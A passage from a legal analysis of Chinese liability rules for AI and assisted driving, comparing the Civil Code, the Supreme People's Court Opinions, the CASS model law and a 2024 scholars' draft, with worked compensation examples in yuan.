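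National Business Daily is too optimistic in saying this may stop carmakers from shifting blame through last-second handovers, in which the system switches itself off just before a collision and tells the driver to take over. The victim still has to prove that the handover, or the failure before it, was a defect. A warning one second before impact is useless to almost any driver, but the producer may reply that a Level 2 driver should already have been watching.

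A criminal case supports that reply. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, a model decision that lower courts should consult in similar cases, about dangerous driving by a person it called Wang Mouqun. The court explained that a driver who switches on an assistance system is still the person driving and remains responsible for safety. The case did not concern compensation or divide liability between driver and producer, but a civil court would probably also find fault in a driver who stopped watching the road. Under Article 20 of the Opinions, drivers who fit an accessory to evade the system's monitoring face criminal liability if this leads to an accident and their conduct amounts to a crime, People's Court Daily reported.

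The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress received a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law for a first reading on 25 August 2026. Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible if a self-driving car broke a traffic rule while its self-driving function was active. The ordinary rules would still apply to cars with only driver assistance. The provision covers traffic violations, so it would not by itself settle who compensates an injured person.

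Some carmakers blur the line between the two kinds of car by advertising Level 2 systems with phrases such as "near Level 3". According to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026), the Opinions allow consumers to bring claims when false or misleading statements about a vehicle's automation or performance harm their interests. Such statements should also weaken a producer's defence that the manual disclosed the system's limits, because a driver who believes the advertisement will probably watch the road less carefully.

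### Dividing a loss of 1,000,000 yuan

In a hypothetical crash, Ms Gao is watching a film while her car's assistance system steers. The system fails to recognise Mr Qian's stationary car and drives into it. After all insurance payments, 1,000,000 yuan of Qian's loss remains. The court finds that Gao was careless and that the system was defective.

Article 1172 of the Civil Code covers people who act separately but cause the same damage. Each pays according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are hard to determine. CCTV News quoted Shen Weixing describing this as responsibility shared between human and machine. Fang Jianzhong describes the shares as proportions of fault between the driver and the product, but a product can't be at fault, and its producer may have been careful. Judges will therefore have to compare Gao's carelessness with a danger in the car, probably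 by asking how much each contributed to the crash.

The table shows what Gao and the carmaker owe, and what Qian receives if Gao can pay only 200,000 yuan.

| The court's finding | Gao owes | The carmaker owes | Qian receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's share is 70 percent and the carmaker's is 30 percent | 700,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| The shares cannot be determined | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan | 700,000 yuan |

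Under Article 1172, Gao and the carmaker each owe only their own share, so Qian cannot make the carmaker cover what Gao fails to pay. If Gao's carelessness and the defect would each have been enough to cause the entire loss, Article 1171 applies instead, and Qian can collect the full 1,000,000 yuan from the carmaker. Under any of these findings, he can instead claim from the dealer whatever the carmaker owes him, but he cannot collect it twice.

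Equal division applies only when the shares of liability are uncertain. If Qian fails to prove a defect, the carmaker owes nothing and Gao owes the full 1,000,000 yuan, but Qian receives only 200,000.

Much therefore depends on the car's records. Under the Opinions, a court can require a producer, seller or operator to hand over whatever true and complete records of the self-driving or assistance system's actions are necessary for the case. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told National Business Daily that carmakers should bear more of the burden of proof because they hold this information. Ji added that the data can protect carmakers, for example by showing that a driver ignored a request to take over.

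The Opinions stop short of reversing the burden of proof. A carmaker that expects a 30 percent share has good reason to produce clear records, because an equal split would cost it another 200,000 yuan. One that expects a 70 percent share would save the same amount if the records were too unclear to determine the shares. Qian would then need the court to demand the data and, if the company refused, to apply the rules on withheld evidence.

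## What the scholars' drafts would change for developers, providers and users

Both drafts would make companies prove they were not at fault in some cases, though under different conditions. The scholars' draft of 2024 also has rules on users, insurance and claims between companies, which the first version of the CASS model law lacks.

### The drafts and their versions

A CASS research group on AI ethics review and regulation published version 1.0 of the model law in August 2023. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), and version 2.0 appeared by 2024. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues) dates the multilingual edition of version 3.0 to 28 June 2025.

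Version 1.0 deals with compensation only in Article 66. The main change to liability that Zhou and colleagues describe in version 3.0 is a "safe harbour" for generative AI, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. They present it as a balance between innovation and accountability, especially where causation is uncertain or many parties contributed to the harm. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated proposal, probably the same one, that would strengthen the safe harbour for generative AI providers. The description of version 3.0 doesn't set out the conditions, which matter a great deal because victims already tend to lose when causation is uncertain.

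The rules below are from version 1.0, and later versions may have changed them. At least the definition of a user has the same wording in version 3.0, as quoted by Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*.

The scholars' draft dates from 16 March 2024. Its seven authors include Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and Zheng Zhifeng, who wrote the article on AI product liability discussed earlier. Its liability chapter runs from Article 82 to Article 93.

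### Providers

Under Article 66 of the CASS model law, a developer or provider that fails to perform a duty under the law must pay if the AI infringes an individual's rights and causes damage, unless it proves that it was not at fault. The duties include testing a system before release, managing its risks, keeping risk records for at least three years and telling people that they are dealing with AI (DigiChina, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, 2023).

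Fault is presumed under this rule, but the victim apparently has to prove a breach of duty first. A victim who can show that a company skipped its safety tests has already proved most of what is needed to establish fault. The presumption would help victims much more if courts made the company prove that it had performed its duties, but the wording doesn't make clear which side has to prove this.

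Article 66 is more favourable to victims on the amount of compensation. Courts would base it on the victim's loss or the company's gain. If both were hard to determine, they would set a sum that fitted the circumstances. That would help people who can prove damage to their reputation but can't put a figure on it.

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides providers into two groups. Under Article 85, an ordinary provider is liable if its AI causes damage and the provider has failed to perform its duties under the draft. The victim presumably has to prove the breach, since the article does not shift the burden of proof. A provider of "critical AI" is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault, and the victim does not need to identify a breach.

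Article 50 defines critical AI to include:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure.
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity.
- Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use.

Regulators would identify critical AI and announce the results. The draft does not explain what happens if a dangerous system injures someone before regulators have listed it. A court could apply the definition of critical AI directly, which would be fairer to the victim, but the provider would object that it had no warning of the stricter rule.

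Both drafts tie a provider's liability to duties in the new law, but a provider might perform all of those duties and still be careless in some other way. The victim would then have to sue under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, and neither draft expressly preserves that claim. A court should allow the claim, because a law meant to protect people from AI would otherwise leave some of them worse off.

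### Developers

The CASS model law holds developers to the same standard as providers. It defines developers as those who only do research and development, so a company that both builds and runs a chatbot counts as a provider. Their duties differ. After a security incident, for example, the developer must notify the providers, who must inform users and the authorities. Article 66 does not say how to divide the loss when a developer and a provider are both liable, so courts would have to use the Civil Code's general rules on shared responsibility.

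Developers are better off than providers under the scholars' draft. Article 85 imposes liability only on providers. Under Article 86, a developer is liable if it has failed to perform its duties and someone's use of the AI causes damage. It then bears "corresponding" liability, presumably a share that reflects its part in the harm. The draft does not presume the developer's fault, even for critical AI. This is odd, because the developer usually holds the training records that the victim would need.

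Under Article 90, a company that builds or runs an unlawful service on someone else's foundation model is liable for it. The provider of the underlying model becomes jointly liable if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and did nothing. The developer of the underlying model must also sign a contract with the developer, provider or user of the AI built on it, covering permitted uses and legal liability. The contract can settle which side bears the loss, but it should not bind a victim who never signed it.

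### Users

The CASS model law makes those who use AI responsible for their own activities as a general principle, but it has no article on when a user must pay compensation, so the Civil Code's fault rule would still apply. The model law defines users as people who use AI in accordance with its capabilities and purposes. Read literally, this definition excludes someone who tricks a system into doing what its designers tried to prevent.

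Article 86 of the scholars' draft makes users liable if they are at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. But Article 95 exempts people who use AI for personal or family affairs from the entire law. Anyone they harm would have to rely on the Civil Code, which also bases liability on fault, so little would change.

Liu and Ma argue that users' duties should vary more than this. Ordinary users of generative AI would generally have to label and check its output. Professional users whose work creates high risks would also have to manage those risks, control the quality of the data they enter and keep the system up to date. A court could reach a similar result under Article 86 by expecting more care from a hospital than from a student, but the article contains no guidance on this.

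### Sharing the loss

Under Article 88 of the scholars' draft, a provider or user that has paid a victim can recover the money from the producer or seller of a defective AI product. The Civil Code's current product rules give producers and sellers claims against each other, but contain no such provision for an AI provider that is neither.

Article 91 lets victims claim directly from the insurer of a provider or user, and the wrongdoer pays whatever the insurance does not cover. Article 26 encourages companies to buy insurance but does not require it. Insurers could inspect a company's safety measures and raise the premium or end the contract if the company neglected them. A careless company might then lose its cover when future victims were most likely to need it.

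Article 89 allows punitive damages when a wrongdoer knows of significant safety risks and fails to act, and the circumstances are serious. Unlike Article 1207 of the Civil Code, it covers services as well as products and does not require death or serious damage to health. Neither article gives a formula for the amount.

| Issue | Present law | CASS model law, version 1.0 | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
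| Provider | Fault, unless a statute sets another standard | Presumed fault after a breach of duty (Art. 66) | Breach of duty; presumed fault for critical AI (Art. 85) |
| Developer | Fault, unless a statute sets another standard | Same as provider (Art. 66) | Breach of duty (Art. 86) |
| User | Fault, unless a statute sets another standard | No compensation rule | Fault, unless another law applies (Art. 86) |
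| Notice from a victim | Civil Code, Art. 1195; Opinions, Art. 7 | No rule | Covers infringement by users (Art. 87) |
| Defective product | No-fault liability of producer and seller | No rule | Keeps the product liability claim (Art. 88) |
| Recourse for an AI provider that has paid | No special rule | No rule | Against producer and seller (Art. 88) |
| Insurance | Special rules for traffic accidents | No rule | Direct claim against the insurer (Art. 91) |

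### Fines and relief for compliance

The two drafts set similar administrative fines, which go to the state. A company that refuses to correct a violation could pay up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum is 50 million yuan or a share of the previous year's revenue, 4 percent in the CASS model law and 5 percent in the scholars' draft. Managers and other staff directly responsible could pay up to 1 million yuan themselves.

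The main article on fines in the CASS model law covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51. It leaves out Article 33, which contains the duty to test a system before release, and this looks like a drafting mistake. A company that skipped the tests could owe compensation under Article 66 but escape this fine.

Both drafts would allow lighter penalties, or none, for companies with effective compliance systems. Under Article 69 of the CASS model law, such a company can avoid administrative punishment, and prosecutors may decide not to charge it. Article 93 of the scholars' draft allows authorities to reduce or waive administrative and criminal penalties if the company also cooperates. Neither article reduces what the company owes a victim, although its compliance records could help it prove it was not at fault.

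Both drafts offer companies in supervised trials some reduction of liability, but neither specifies whether this applies to compensation for victims. It should not, because a victim who never agreed to take part in a trial should not have to bear the losses it causes.

### Three cases under the drafts

The man who sued in Hangzhou over a false chatbot answer would still lose under both drafts, because he could prove neither a loss nor that the answer had influenced his decisions. Suppose a chatbot gives another user a wrong deadline, and she relies on it and forfeits a deposit of 20,000 yuan. No article of the CASS model law requires every answer to be accurate, so she would have to point to another breach, such as missing risk management. She would also have to persuade the court that a purely financial loss counts as an infringement of her rights.

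The scholars' draft would strengthen her claim. It requires providers to tell users about the limits of their systems and to take measures to prevent "false and harmful information". If the chatbot is itself a foundation model large enough to count as critical AI, the provider must also disprove fault. The burden of proof would then depend on the model's size, even though a wrong deadline does the same damage regardless. A provider with good warnings and safeguards, like the one in Hangzhou, would probably still win.

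In the second case, a defect causes a robotaxi to hit a cyclist, who suffers losses of 1,000,000 yuan. The CASS model law treats devices that contain AI as part of the AI, so Article 66 covers the car. The carmaker could argue that this newer, more specific law replaces no-fault product liability with presumed fault. Article 66 does not require that result, but a final statute should expressly rule it out.

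Article 88 of the scholars' draft would let the cyclist claim from the producer or seller, or from the robotaxi company as the provider of what is almost certainly critical AI. If the robotaxi company had liability cover of 600,000 yuan and could not disprove fault, the insurer would pay that sum and the company would pay the remaining 400,000 yuan. The company could then recover its 400,000 yuan from the carmaker. The article doesn't specify whether it could recover the full amount if its own poor maintenance had contributed to the crash.

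In the third case, a user deliberately gets a chatbot to write a smear about a restaurant owner and publishes it. The owner loses 40,000 yuan before she notifies the provider and another 60,000 yuan because the provider ignores her. Article 87 of the scholars' draft makes the provider jointly liable with the user for the additional 60,000 yuan, so she can claim all 100,000 yuan from the user or 60,000 yuan of it from the provider. If the provider knew or should have known about the smear from the beginning, it is jointly liable for all 100,000 yuan.

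The Civil Code's notice rule and know-or-should-know rule would lead to the same amounts. Article 87 mainly adds detail for AI, such as blocking prompts and alerting the user to the risk of infringement. Version 1.0 of the CASS model law has no notice rule, so the owner would use the Civil Code against both. She might also argue under Article 66 of the model law that the provider breached Article 14, which forbids AI activities that infringe people's reputation.

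When a chatbot makes up a smear by itself, as in the Nanjing lawyer's case, the victim would use Article 85 and argue that the provider had failed to take measures against false information. Article 87 does not help because there is no infringing user. The Article 85 claim does not depend on notice, so it would cover the first false answer. Article 7 of the Opinions leaves in doubt whether the provider is liable for that answer.

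### Open-source developers

Open-source developers usually can't control how others use or change the code or models they publish. The Opinions therefore tell courts to grant them "appropriate" exemptions from liability, taking into account the type of licence, its restrictions, safety measures and how much the developer disclosed.

A more specific exemption covers free code. If a developer or provider releases some of the code modules needed to build AI software as free, open-source code, and publicly explains what they do and their security risks, a court may find it not liable when someone else's use of them causes an infringement. Drafters at the Supreme People's Court reasoned that people who earn nothing from a licence and have little control over later users should owe a lower duty of care, according to An Ranran (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*.

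Courts "may" apply the exemption but do not have to, and it is unclear whether "some code modules" includes a complete trained model. The exemption also appears in the intellectual property part of the Opinions. A developer whose free code steered a robot into a worker could argue that the same reasoning applies, but a court might not agree.

Zhang and colleagues' draft is blunter. Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI altogether, with no duty to disclose risks, though the developer would still be subject to the Civil Code and could be liable for fault. Article 90 frees the provider of an open-source foundation model from joint liability for what others build on it, even if the provider knew of the illegal activity. This exemption is too broad when a company gives its model away but earns money from related services and could cut off a customer it knows is breaking the law.

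Version 1.0 of the CASS model law encourages open-source platforms but has no exemption for their developers. Zhou and colleagues report that Version 3.0 adds incentives for open source, but they do not describe these as exemptions from paying compensation.

The Opinions take the better approach, because only a developer that discloses risks can receive the specific exemption. A statute could keep that condition and make the result more predictable by changing "may" to "must".

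### Objections to the liability rules

People from both drafting groups discussed AI legislation in a 2024 journal forum, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*. The editors noted that most academics had come to favour an AI law, but that its aims, structure and specific rules were still highly controversial.

In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the CASS model law as centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft as flexible and tiered. At least four of the five are named among the contributors to version 3.0, so they are not entirely outside observers. This contrast fits the drafts' rules on licences and regulators better than their rules on compensation. For critical AI, the scholars' draft is the stricter of the two, because the victim does not have to prove that the provider breached a duty.

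Article 85 makes the liability standard depend partly on how regulators classify the system. Xu Rongling's view that the standard should depend on the right the victim has lost, not on risk, counts against this. The objection is strongest for foundation models that are classified by their size. It is much weaker for AI that can kill people, because the risk category and the right at stake largely coincide.

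Article 87 is headed "Safe Harbor", but its text only describes when a provider must pay. The text therefore fits Xu Wei's argument, in a 2024 article on generative AI, that the notice rule is a ground for liability and does not exempt anyone. On that view, a provider that reacts promptly to a notice avoids liability for ignoring it but may still be liable for earlier carelessness. Xu also wanted a time limit on the duty to stop harmful content from recurring, and Article 87 has none.

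### Prospects for a national law

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030, calls for better AI laws. It also calls for work to "explore" rules on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users, as the Supreme People's Court noted when it issued the Opinions. That wording does not commit the government to a deadline or a standard of liability.

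In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The committee's plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 19 bills for a first reading, but an AI law is not among them. The plan includes AI among the preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft promptly and which the committee will review when circumstances permit. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is one of the 19 and has already had its first reading, so new rules for self-driving cars will probably come before a general AI law.

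The government sounds more eager to legislate. The State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on a comprehensive law for the healthy development of AI. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, also promised to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Scholars keep proposing models for such a law, and Caixin covered another draft, from Zhejiang University, in October.

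Even a comprehensive law might say little about compensation. Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS told Legal Daily that China should regulate particular fields first and pass a general law once legislators understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. Zhi wants the liability of developers, providers and users clarified within three to five years. Dai Xin of Peking University would focus on a framework that sets out the values at stake and who makes which decisions. If legislators adopt only such a framework, victims will still have to bring most claims under the Civil Code and, unless another statute helps them, prove fault.
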